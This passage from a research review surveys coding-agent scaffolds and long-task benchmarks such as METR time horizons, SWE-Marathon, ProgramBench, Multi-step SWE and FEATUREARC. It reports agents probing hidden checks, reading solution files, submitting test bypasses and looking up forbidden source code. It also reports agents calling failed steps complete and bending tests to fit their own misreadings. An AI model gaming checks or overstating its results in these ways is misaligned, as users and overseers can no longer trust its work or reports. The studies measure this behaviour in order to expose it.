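More elaborate scaffolds ought to suit machine-learning engineering, because a search can rank attempts by their validation scores and parallel agents can try different approaches. Brilliantov and colleagues tested this on MLE-bench, a set of past machine-learning competitions. Most of their experiments used GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 24 hours and one graphics processor per task.

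The study first compared two ways of producing a single solution in six hours. In one, the model wrote a complete script from a description of the data, and its only feedback was an error message if the script crashed. In the other, it could open the data, run code and debug for itself. Direct access had the largest effect in the study, greatly improving the results of the strongest models and also helping a weaker one, Gemma 4.

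They then linked such sessions into a search similar to tree of thoughts, except that each branch is a finished solution. One version always continued from the latest solution, and another from the best. A third balanced promising branches against less-explored ones, and a fourth started from scratch each time. None was reliably better than the others. The largest gap between versions was 2.7 percentile points on the human leaderboard, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +6.6.

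A plain loop won medals significantly more often than any of the search strategies, although its average leaderboard position was not clearly better than that of two of them. The agent worked in one session for the full 24 hours, with tools for submitting results, running background jobs and checking the remaining time. Whenever the model ended its turn, the scaffold prompted it to continue. The agent was also better at choosing which of its solutions to submit. On average, its choice was 1.9 percentile points below its best solution, compared with 6.8 for the version that kept starting from scratch.

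Brilliantov and colleagues next added other agents to this loop, on 14 of the tasks:

| Arrangement | Tasks with a medal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.7% | 48.2–62.9 |
| One agent that delegates to others | 45.2% | 38.1–54.8 |
| Three independent agents | 52.4% | 42.8–61.9 |
| Three agents that exchange messages | 33.3% | 23.8–40.5 |

The three agents shared one machine, which may have slowed them down, so the table doesn't show what three agents could do with three machines. On the same hardware, though, agents that exchanged messages did much worse than agents that didn't. Much of the gap came from how the teams chose which solution to submit. If each team had submitted its best solution, the teams that exchanged messages would have won medals on 53.0% of tasks, and the teams that didn't would have won them on 60.7%.

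Brilliantov and colleagues also ran four published scaffolds for machine-learning engineering, with equal time and hardware. None beat the plain loop with the strongest models. With Gemma 4, the MLEvolve scaffold averaged higher than the loop, but the difference was within the margin of error.

### Keeping a run going for 12 hours

*EdgeBench*, a benchmark from ByteDance (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), needed a scaffold for runs of 12 hours or more, and in some cases 72. Its 134 tasks cover software, science, mathematics and other fields, and took experts an average of 57 hours. The basic scaffold keeps one session going, stops the agent from quitting early and restarts it after a crash. The agent can submit its work to a hidden grader at any time and get back a score or a diagnosis, which is more feedback than most engineers get.

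They compared this basic scaffold with two additions on 14 tasks. One was Codex's goal mode, in which the model sets a goal at the start and marks it complete only after validating the result. The other was the Ralph loop, which starts a fresh session on the same files at least every two hours. Each new session reads a progress file, to which the scaffold adds the grader's feedback.

Neither addition raised GPT-5.5's average score much. It went from 42.6 to 43.1 with goal mode and to 43.4 with the Ralph loop. The older GPT-5.4 rose from 26.1 to 31.8 with goal mode and to 27.6 with the Ralph loop. Scores on some tasks changed much more. The Ralph loop raised GPT-5.5's score from 15.3 to 25.2 on rewriting part of the video program FFmpeg, but lowered it from 72.4 to 52.6 on building a compiler. With at most three runs per task and setting, some of these changes are probably due to chance.

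Two other experiments in *EdgeBench* show that keeping earlier work matters more. On 17 tasks, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run, compared with 36.1 for the best of six separate two-hour attempts that each started from nothing. The model therefore gained by building on its earlier work, not only by having more chances to get lucky.

The other experiment compared context windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens on 42 tasks. The agent scored 5.8 points higher with the larger window after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. It could keep files and summaries in both cases, so these evidently left out something useful.

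### Recording the state of a project

StateHarness, a scaffold by Zou and colleagues, adds several files to Claude Code to keep better records. One contains the current problem and hypothesis, another logs findings, edits, test results and decisions, and a third lists callers, tests and documents that a change may affect. Before the model changes a function's interface or deletes a file, the scaffold searches the project for code that depends on it. As the model works, the scaffold gives it a short summary drawn from these records.

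The table shows results with Claude Sonnet 5 on 37 series of related bugs, in which each series has to be fixed in order in one codebase. A regression is something that worked before the agent's changes and failed afterwards:

| Scaffold | Bugs fixed | Regressions | Leftover inconsistencies | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 35.1% | 16 | 60 | 300 s |
| StateHarness | 39.5% | 23 | 43 | 383 s |
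| LongHorizon-Harness | 32.5% | 47 | 69 | 2,214 s |

If the total was 114 bugs, which fits the percentages, StateHarness fixed five more bugs than plain Claude Code and caused seven more regressions. The version with a manager and an auditor took over seven times as long as Claude Code and did worse on every measure. On five long command-line tasks, however, this version averaged a reward of 0.525, compared with 0.427 for Claude Code and 0.576 for StateHarness. Separate reviewers can help on some tasks and hurt on others, but five tasks are too few to show which tasks benefit.

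In a test of successive refactorings, which restructure code without changing what it does, StateHarness completed 35.3% of the series and Claude Code 29.4%. These figures would fit 6 and 5 out of 17 series, so the difference may be a single series. The gain was more convincing in cleaning up related imports, calls and documentation, where accuracy rose from 87.0% to 95.4%. The requested changes themselves improved by only 1.3 points. This pattern is consistent with the records helping the model keep track of the wider effects of a change.

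In one example, Claude Code and StateHarness both found the cause of a bug in sqlglot, a program that translates between database languages, and made a broad repair to shared code. Claude Code ran the tests for the language in the bug report and stopped when they passed, leaving ten regressions elsewhere. StateHarness prompted the model to run the tests for every file it had changed. One test failed, and the model replaced the repair with a narrower one that broke nothing.

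### Where added structure still helps

One view of these results is that scaffolds supply what training left out, and the other is that stronger models make most of the added structure unnecessary. Both views assume that a model still needs the basic loop, because training cannot teach it what is in a particular company's files.

There is a strong case for adding little to that loop for machine-learning competitions and for bug fixes that take a person up to a few hours. On the bug fixes, capable models did about as well in a bare command-line scaffold as in a full product. In the competitions, a single long session matched or beat search trees and teams of agents. Both kinds of task give the agent frequent, fairly clear feedback, and in bug fixing the project's existing design also settles many of the decisions.

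Added structure clearly helps weaker models, as the plan file did for the smallest Nemotron, and it helps any model whose work outgrows its context window. It probably also helps with series of dependent changes, where the model has to return to files it edited much earlier. The evidence for this comes from a single study, which used small samples and found more regressions with the added structure on one of its tests.

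The two views also describe different stages of the same development. Early models had seen little agent work, so programmers wrote the missing habits into scaffolds. Developers then trained models inside agent loops, and the models learned some of those habits. This fits Newman's claim about data well. But habits learned this way may depend on the scaffold used in training. Liu and Han cite a finding that models fine-tuned on one scaffold's records lost up to 29 points when run on another.

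Better records do not ensure that a model acts on them. In one of Zou and colleagues' long tasks, the agent had to reproduce a compression method from a research paper. It measured its results, found that they missed the targets, wrote in its notes that further calibration might be needed, and stopped. In another task, it noted that its tests covered 85.9% of the code's branches instead of the requested 90%, then raised coverage to 98.6%. The scaffold kept a record of the unfinished work in both cases, but whether that work was finished depended on the model.

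## Single long engineering tasks that agents have and have not completed

In 2023, critics who doubted that language models could complete long projects had little direct evidence, because few agents could attempt one. Researchers have since measured how long a software task agents can complete, using the time people take to do the task as its length. They have also given agents single projects that would take a person weeks, such as writing a compiler.

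### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates a task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it should complete at a chosen success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons at 50% and 80%, based on more than a hundred software tasks. METR calculates them as follows:

1. Estimate how long each task takes a human expert.
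2. Run the agent on every task several times (about eight, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*).
3. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the logarithm of the human time.
4. Find the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve is logistic, and one way to write it is

$$P(\text{success}\mid t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{k}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the formula gives one half. It gives 80% when $(t/h)^k$ is a quarter.

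A horizon of 12 hours refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the agent may finish them much faster. The agent fails about half of the tasks near its horizon, and some that are far shorter.

### The trend since GPT-4

GPT-4, which Newman assessed in 2023, has a 50% horizon of about four minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. It found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

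*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. The new estimates were 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and the doubling time for time horizons since 2024 was 89 days.

In May 2026, METR added a measurement of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It can't follow the trend much further until it has more long tasks that the best models sometimes fail.

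Estimates near this limit also depend more on how the data are analysed. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. The estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours in February 2026 and about 12 hours in later figures.

In the February estimates, the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 was 63 minutes, about a fourteenth of its 50% horizon. That gap is nearly four doublings. If both horizons kept doubling every 89 days, a model that could do 14.5-hour tasks with 80% reliability would come about 11 months after Opus 4.6.

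### What the trend means for the 2023 argument

GPT-4 was as limited as the critics said, with a time horizon of four minutes. By early 2026, the best agents could complete about half of METR's software tasks that take an expert 12 hours. Tasks of that length usually involve forming hypotheses, running code and changing the plan, which Newman expected models to struggle with.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. According to the decoding claim, models can't adapt to mistakes.

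The shape of the curve doesn't fit LeCun's formula well either. If an agent had a constant chance of a fatal error in each hour's worth of work and succeeded on half of 14.5-hour tasks, it would succeed on 80% of 4.7-hour tasks and only 0.1% of 145-hour tasks. The curve fitted to Opus 4.6 reaches 80% at 63 minutes, and extending it to 145 hours gives 23%. Opus 4.6 therefore fails more short tasks than the formula predicts, and its success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

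Recovery from errors could produce this pattern, but so could differences between tasks. Some short tasks may require knowledge the model lacks, while some long ones consist mostly of routine work. The 23% figure is only an illustration, because 145 hours is far longer than any task METR used to fit the curve.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post about OpenAI's latest flagship model, comes closer to testing the computation claim because it measures what the model can do without writing out any reasoning. The estimated 50% horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes but could be from 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because the model solves nearly all the test tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that such horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028. Astra also did much better than earlier models on tasks that need several steps in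 sequence, such as following a chain of lookups.

Models can therefore do more work before their first written token than they could in 2023. They can still do far less this way than agents that reason in writing and use tools, although the two sets of tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) says that the original tasks behind METR's trend all involved software engineering or research and ranged from one second to 16 hours. It also says that AI abilities vary greatly between kinds of work. Even some software projects take much longer than 16 hours, which is two working days. Moving a company's billing system to a new database, for example, could take a team months.

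### Large projects with something to copy

Several companies have described much larger projects. In February 2026, Anthropic published Nicholas Carlini's account of building a C compiler with a team of Claude agents working in parallel. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, has written about its experiments with long-running autonomous coding, and Cloudflare has described rebuilding the web framework Next.js with AI in one week. Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust is a similar project.

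Anthropic and Cursor sell the agents they write about, and companies choose which projects to publish. One finished program can show that a task is possible, but to learn how often agents succeed, researchers need to repeat the task and count the failures.

Most of these projects also had an existing program to imitate. Newman had asked what feedback a model would get on the quality of its work. For a port, the old program can provide much of this feedback, because an agent can run both versions on the same input and treat any difference as a possible mistake. An agent can check a new C compiler against an established one such as gcc in the same way. These comparisons provide plentiful, specific feedback that nobody has to write by hand, but they don't measure whether the new code is easy to read or extend.

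Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, tested agents on 20 projects, several of which closely resemble those in the companies' accounts:

| Project | Hidden checks |
|---|---|
| Write a C compiler in Rust | 896 comparisons with gcc |
| Port Kubernetes, which manages servers, from Go to Rust | about 3,600 integration tests |
| Reimplement Next.js | 370 tests in a browser |
| Build a Java language server (which gives editors information about code) in Rust | 68,186 comparisons with an existing server |
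| Build a Slack-like chat service | 143 tests, plus an agent that tries out the interface |

The other projects include training small models and speeding up code for particular chips. Every project has a reference solution written by a person, so all are possible. Most come with visible tests that the agent can run as it works, while stricter hidden tests determine the result. Human experts would need an estimated 40 to 400 hours for each project.

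Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of model and scaffold, including Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, five times on each project. None succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts. An attempt that falls just short of the requirements counts as a failure.

The agents had between two and ten hours per project and didn't know the limit. Some might have finished with more time, or planned better if they had known the limit. Extending the curve for Opus 4.6 to tasks of 40 and 400 hours predicts success rates of 37% and 15%. A result below 30% is roughly in line with that, although the models and tasks are different.

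Attempts used an average of 27.2 million tokens, but a few very long runs raised that figure. The median was 7.6 million, and the largest run used 877 million. The models wrote about 0.5% of these tokens, or roughly 140,000 per attempt on average. Nearly all the rest was earlier context that the scaffold resent with each call.

Longer runs weren't more successful. Among attempts at the same project, the 20% that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the 20% that used the most passed 8.3%. Agents tend to keep working when they are in trouble, so this doesn't mean that they should stop sooner.

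Tests are also less useful as feedback when an agent tries to get around them. In 13.8% of attempts, the agent took at least one step towards cheating, such as probing the hidden checks or reading a solution file. In 10.2%, it submitted work containing a clear bypass. The share was 26% for GPT-5.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. None of the 132 bypasses that Desai and colleagues identified passed, though they say their audit could have missed others. Most companies don't build this many defences into their own tests, so an agent's report that everything passes deserves some suspicion.

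### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

A reference program is most useful to an agent that knows which inputs to try. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents a compiled program and its documentation, without the source code or any tests. The agent could run the program any number of times but couldn't read its machine code or use the internet. It had to write a new program that behaved the same way, in any language and with any design.

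The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the video program FFmpeg and the database SQLite. The median original program has 8,635 lines of code. Another agent wrote the hidden tests by trying inputs on the original program and recording how the program behaved. The median program has 770 tests, and a solution counts only if it passes every one. If the tests were independent, a solution with a 99.9% chance of passing each would pass all 770 only 46% of the time.

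When the paper appeared in May 2026, none of the nine models tested had fully rebuilt any program. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. The agents had six hours and up to 1,000 steps, but in 98.1% of runs they submitted their work before reaching either limit.

Yang and colleagues also reconstructed how each codebase grew during a run. The table shows four of the models. "Largest edit" is the share of the final code that came from one turn, as a median, and the last column gives the share of programs on which the model passed at least 95% of the tests:

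| Model | Median commands | Largest edit | Changes to existing files | Average cost | Nearly rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 17 | 96–100% | 1.2 | $0.33 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 53% | 10.1 | $1.51 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 157 | 67% | 3.3 | $3.81 | 3.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 868 | 44% | 18.3 | $27.09 | 1.6% |

(The paper gives both 96% and 100% for GPT 5.4's largest edit.)

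GPT 5.4 had a terminal, hours of time and the original program to compare its work with, yet it wrote almost all of its code in one go. In 39.5% of its runs, it never changed a file after creating it. This is very close to the single pass that the critics described, but an inability to delete text can't be the cause, because the scaffold let the model edit anything.

The habit could come from training, which would fit the data claim, or from the settings. Yang and colleagues used each vendor's defaults, which may favour quick and cheap answers. Typically, between a quarter and a third of the commands in these runs examined the original program. At that rate, GPT 5.4 would have used only about five commands to examine it, although one command can try several inputs.

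Revising more did not reliably produce a better program. Sonnet 4.6 made over five times as many changes to existing files as Opus 4.7 and cost seven times as much, but fewer of its programs came close to matching the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro also revised its files often, and none of its programs came close. Editing can help only after an agent finds the right differences between its program and the original.

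Solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests were also shorter than the originals, with a median of 1,173 lines in three files compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files. Some of the missing code may handle cases that the solutions got wrong or that the tests didn't cover. ProgramBench does not measure whether the solutions are maintainable.

Access to the source code would have made the benchmark much less informative. When Yang and colleagues allowed internet access but told the models not to cheat, a panel of nine AI judges flagged 36% of Sonnet 4.6's runs, mostly for looking up the original code. The judges often disagreed, so the true rate of cheating is uncertain.

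Scores rose within a week of the paper's date. On 12 May 2026, Lieret (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 had solved the first task at both of the high reasoning settings tried, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other. At its highest setting, GPT-5.5 also beat Opus 4.7 on every measure. Because GPT-5.5 is a newer model than GPT 5.4, the improvement can't be credited to the settings alone.

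By September, Claude Fable 5.1 had apparently scored 7% on ProgramBench, or about 14 programs, and ranked third out of 66 models, according to Vals AI's independent test results in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's safeguards made the earlier Claude Fable 5 switch to a less capable model on all of ProgramBench. If Fable 5.1 did the same, its score may understate what it can do.

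### From a proposal to a working feature

More often, engineers have to add a feature that no older program already handles, such as partial refunds in a company's billing system. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of work with 100 tasks from 29 large software systems. Each task starts from an enhancement proposal, a document in which an open-source community describes a change and the reasons for it before anyone writes the code. One Python proposal, for example, was to replace the language's parser, which works out the structure of a program.

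The proposals average about 5,000 words, and the systems average 2.4 million lines of code. The human solutions change an average of about 5,500 lines across 65 files, compared with 38 lines in fewer than three files for the average fix on SWE-bench Verified. The proposals mention only 7.3% of the classes (named units of code) that the human solutions change, so the agent has to work out where most of the changes belong.

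Peng and colleagues tested six models in five scaffolds, except for two unavailable combinations. Each agent had one attempt at each task, with up to six hours and no internet access. To pass, it had to produce the new behaviour without breaking the system's existing behaviour.

Claude Opus 5 did best, completing 14% of the tasks in two scaffolds, Claude Code (about $15 per task) and mini-SWE-agent (about $44). No other model exceeded 5% in any scaffold. With only 100 tasks, the margin of error on 14% is about seven points either way, so the difference between these results and the 13% Opus 5 scored in a third scaffold could be due to chance.

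Many of the failed attempts were partly right. In Claude Code, Opus 5 passed 52.7% of the tests for new behaviour and completed 26.3% of the proposals' sections. But it passed only 73% of the tests for existing behaviour, all of which had passed before it started. Some of these failures may come from single mistakes, since a change that stops the system from compiling makes all of its tests fail.

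Existing tests can reveal that an agent has broken something, but not whether a new feature does what the proposal intended. The agent has to write its own tests for that, and if it has misread the proposal, those tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding.

Peng and colleagues then gave three of the agents more guidance from the human solutions, listing the files involved and describing the interfaces that the new code should have. The share of tasks completed rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, to 34% at most. Finding the right places to change was therefore a large part of the difficulty, though some of the gain came from the interfaces, which settled part of the design in advance.

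## How agents fare when they must build on their own code

In Lolbench, agents submitted their work once, after adding features to systems that experienced developers had already organised. But whoever writes the first version of a program usually has to extend it several times without knowing what the next request will be.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) sets agents exercises of this kind. In one, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files for text. Later requests add support for JavaScript and C++, then searches based on the structure of the code, then automatic fixes, and finally support for Go, Rust and Java. A first version that assumes Python throughout can pass the first tests as easily as one that keeps each language's rules separate, but it causes more work when the second and fifth requests add languages.

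Repeatedly extending the same code tests an agent's drafting and revision more sharply than one long task does. Early design choices constrain later work, and bugs the agent missed affect new code that calls the faulty functions. Planning ahead also helps less because the agent hasn't seen the later requests, so it has to reorganise code that already works.

### Sixty-nine tasks in 574 steps

In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) tested this on a larger scale, with 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps each. Each step is a complete request with a time budget of two to four hours. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for Lua 5.1, then updates it for each version through 5.5. Lua 5.3 adds a separate integer type, so some numerical results that were right for 5.2 are wrong for 5.3. In other tasks, the agent upgrades a web application through successive releases of Rails, or speeds up a cryptographic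 library one group of functions at a time.

About half the tasks start from an empty or skeleton folder, so the first step can be very large. For a PHP interpreter, the reference solution to the first step has about 37,000 lines.

Every later step starts from the code the agent left behind, right or wrong. A hidden verifier checks the new behaviour and, in most tasks, the behaviour that earlier steps established. The agent passes a step only if it passes every check, and solves a task only if it passes every step. Nine models attempted each task four times:

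| Model | Steps passed | Tasks solved | Tasks solved at least once in four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8% | 18.5% | 31.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.1% | 17.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40.1% | 10.1% | 27.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37.7% | 10.1% | 21.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.7% | 6.9% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35.8% | 6.5% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 24.4% | 4.0% | 8.7% |
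| MiMo 2.6 Pro | 22.1% | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 13.9% | 1.4% | 2.9% |

Thirty-eight of the tasks were not solved by any model. The ranking of the top models is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 11.6% to 25.7%.

If Opus 5.5 passed each step independently 56.8% of the time, it would solve about 6% of five-step tasks and 1% of eight-step tasks. It solved far more, so its passes must be concentrated in certain tasks. Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step and only 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Some of this gap must come from some tasks being harder than others, and some may come from faults in the inherited code. Zeng and colleagues can't separate the two, because they did not also run each step from a correct starting point.

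For every model, the share of rollouts that had passed every step so far fell most sharply between the first and second fifths of a task. For Opus 5.5, this share fell from 54.7% in the first fifth to 19.2% in the last.

Results also varied with the kind of work. The models solved 15.0% of tasks that involved speeding up code and 13.9% of migrations, but only 5.1% of tasks that involved adding the features of successive releases. They solved 2.9% of tasks like the Lua one, in which the agent builds a system and then changes its behaviour version by version. Those tasks require the most revision, but they also all start without an existing implementation, so revision may not be why they were the hardest.

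### Why failing agents stopped

Few agents failed because they ran out of time. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit, and for six of the models the median failed step ended with 77 to 93 minutes to spare. Zeng and colleagues had Opus 5.5 classify the final reports from a sample of 2,157 steps, without telling it which model had done the work or whether the step had passed. For the failed steps, they estimate these shares:

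| Final report on a failed step | Share |
|---|---|
| Complete, with no shortcoming named | 52% |
| Names a failing check or missing feature | 26% |
| No final report | 19% |
| Gives the time limit as a reason for stopping | 3% |

The agents that named a problem still had a median of 66 minutes left.

Reports of success were more informative from some models than from others. The verifier failed 43% of all Opus 5.5's steps, but 26% of those the model reported complete without naming a shortcoming. For Grok 4.7, the figures were 86% and 82%, so its reports gave almost no information about whether a step would pass.

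Agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed, even when their own tests repeated a misreading of the specification. In an internet mail task, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the arguments of a command to match a test it had written, although the correct standard was in its folder. In another task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got "not a number" where the documentation required zero. It accepted the result because the code from the previous release gave the same result, and stopped with more than three hours left.

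Zeng and colleagues report that passing runs differed from failing runs of the same steps mainly in what they checked their work against. In a failing run of a migration task, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a library without being asked, which changed how the application handled two web requests. A passing run made the same upgrade but compared the result with the original application, detected the difference and restored the old library. In a task on encrypted connections, a passing run by Opus 5.5 built an independent suite of conformance tests and fixed the bugs it revealed.

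The paper gives examples of this pattern but no counts. Testing against an independent reference isn't always enough, either. A failing Gemini run on the encryption task had tested its work against OpenSSL, an established program, but evidently not on the inputs where it failed.

### Earlier errors that agents do not notice

In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted how often agents notice their own earlier mistakes. They reconstructed 73 features from the histories of open-source projects and divided each into 2 to 10 stages. Ten agents each worked through a feature in one continuous session, so they kept their conversation history as well as their code. The agents were not told whether they had passed a stage.

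The agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked. Opus 5.5 again did best, passing 83.6% of first stages, with 49.3% of its finished features working. Agents got the next stage's new behaviour right 70.2% of the time after passing a stage, compared with 22.6% after failing one. This gap appeared for every agent, and it remained when Wang and colleagues compared different agents on the same stage of the same feature (72.6% against 29.0%). Neither comparison proves that failing one stage causes failure at the next, because each agent fails more often on harder features, and stronger agents are more likely to have passed the previous stage of a given feature.

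The agents' activity logs give more direct evidence. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Agents noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. Three language models labeled the logs, and a human reviewer agreed with 56 of the 60 labels checked. The errors that agents noticed may have been easier to fix, so the repair rate might be lower if they noticed more.

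Agents' own tests were a poor guide to whether their code was correct. When an agent's last test passed, the new behaviour was right in 52.7% of cases, compared with 45.2% when that test failed. After a failed stage, only 24.5% of stages with a passing test were right.

In 321 of the 367 stages that ended on a failing test, the agent attributed the failure to something unrelated or already present. It had checked this in only 23 of those 321 stages, by running the same test on the code it started from. Some of these explanations may have been correct, because the new behaviour was correct in nearly half of the 367 stages.

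The agent seldom failed because information was missing. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent had tested every requirement and passed its own tests but failed the hidden ones. In 46 of them, the specifications stated or implied the behaviour that the agent got wrong.

### How the structure of the code changes

Code can also become harder to extend while it still works. Orlanski and colleagues measured this on 36 Python problems split into a total of 196 stages, called checkpoints. The agent starts a new conversation at each checkpoint and sees only the new specification and its own earlier code. The specification describes what the program should do and leaves its internal design to the agent.

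Their first measure, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, $CC$, which counts the independent paths through a function and rises with every branch. If $SLOC(f)$ is the number of lines of code in function $f$, then

$$\text{mass}(f)=CC(f)\sqrt{SLOC(f)},\qquad \text{erosion}=\frac{\sum_{CC(f)>10}\text{mass}(f)}{\sum_f \text{mass}(f)}$$

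Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20 and ten 25-line functions, each with a complexity of 4. The large function has a mass of 200, the small ones have a combined mass of 200, and erosion is 0.5. If an agent adds a feature by putting five more branches and 44 more lines into the large function, that function's mass rises to 300 and erosion to 0.6. If it writes two more small functions instead, erosion falls to about 0.45.

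Verbosity, their second measure, is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7. On one problem, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. The model wrote a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven command-line options and never moved the repeated logic into a separate function.

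For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 human-maintained Python projects:

| Measure | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Change in erosion per checkpoint or sampled commit | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Change in verbosity per checkpoint or sampled commit | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between agents and human programmers, who were not given the same 36 problems. Each checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small new program, while many of the human projects are large and mature, and a single commit may change very little. The list of wasteful patterns also came partly from agents' own code.

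GPT 5.5 wrote cleaner code when Orlanski and colleagues told it which bad habits to avoid. Its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. In most cases, though, the code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. GPT 5.5 also passed every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, at fewer checkpoints than before (9.2%, down from 14.8%).

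### Whether untidy code causes the later failures

Benchmarks that carry an agent's code forward, including ChainSWE and SWE-Milestone, don't by themselves show whether a later task fails because it is hard or because of the code the agent inherited. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran each later task twice, once starting from the code that the project's developers had written up to that point and once from the agent's own earlier changes. The study used 100 sequences of three changes and ten combinations of model and scaffold, which gave 1,996 pairs of runs.

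Agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. When success also required passing the tests from earlier changes, the gap was 14 points, with agents succeeding 19.6% of the time from their own code and 33.6% otherwise. Most of that gap came from failures already present in the starting code. About two thirds of the agents' own starting points already failed an earlier test, and from those, agents ended with all tests passing only 1.9% of the time.

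The disadvantage disappeared when the agent's earlier code passed all its tests. In those cases, agents scored 2.7 points higher when they started from their own code than when they started from the developers' code (95% interval −0.5 to +6.1). This comparison excludes tasks that the earlier changes had already completed and a few that could not be checked. Pan and colleagues conclude that the disadvantage comes mainly from undetected errors rather than from code that is harder to maintain.

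That is good evidence about short sequences of small changes. The developers' version of a typical change touched 17 lines in one file, so bad structure had little chance to accumulate. Structure might matter more over ten changes than over three.

One of their cases shows how a design fault can stay hidden. An agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which no longer has the function `xrange`. The developer defined a replacement for the whole file, while the agent rewrote only the places that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next one. The third task started from code that included later additions by the project's developers that relied on the replacement, and 8 of the 10 tests failed in the agent's version.

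### How much the scores can show

All-or-nothing scoring makes good work look worse than it is, especially over many steps. In *Multi-step SWE*, a step that asks for faster code fails unless the agent beats the speedup of the reference solution. In 88.2% of the failures on these steps, the code was correct but not fast enough. In *SlopCodeBench*, GPT 5.5's pass rate fell as the standard got stricter. It passed the core tests at 66.8% of checkpoints, all the tests of new behaviour at 28.1%, and all tests, old and new, at 14.8%.

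Partial scores can also be misleading, because a user who relies on the part of a mail server that fails gets no benefit from the other 99%.

None of these scores shows that people would do better. Every step in *Multi-step SWE* has a reference solution, so the work is possible, but no engineer could write a 37,000-line interpreter in four hours. People also misread specifications, and they normally hear about it from colleagues or users. Agents in *FEATUREARC* get no such reports, by design, so its results apply best to agents working unsupervised. The pass rates also don't show how much of the code a project's maintainers would accept. Maintainers might reject a correct change because it is hard to read or doesn't suit the project's design.

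Differences between scaffolds could account for some of the rankings. *Multi-step SWE* ran each model in only one scaffold, with Gemini in mini-SWE-agent and the Claude models in Claude Code. Liu and Han found small average differences between scaffolds on bug fixes but did not test chains of dependent requests. Scaffold differences are less likely to explain Pan and colleagues' main finding, because in all ten combinations agents did worse when they built on their own code.

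*SlopCodeBench* covers models only up to GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.7, which newer models have since replaced. Its results don't suggest that code structure improves with each release. Average erosion fell from 0.73 for GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT 5.5, but rose from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7. *Multi-step SWE* and *FEATUREARC* include much newer models, and even the best of them failed most of the tasks.

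### Failing to revise, revising badly or not seeing the need

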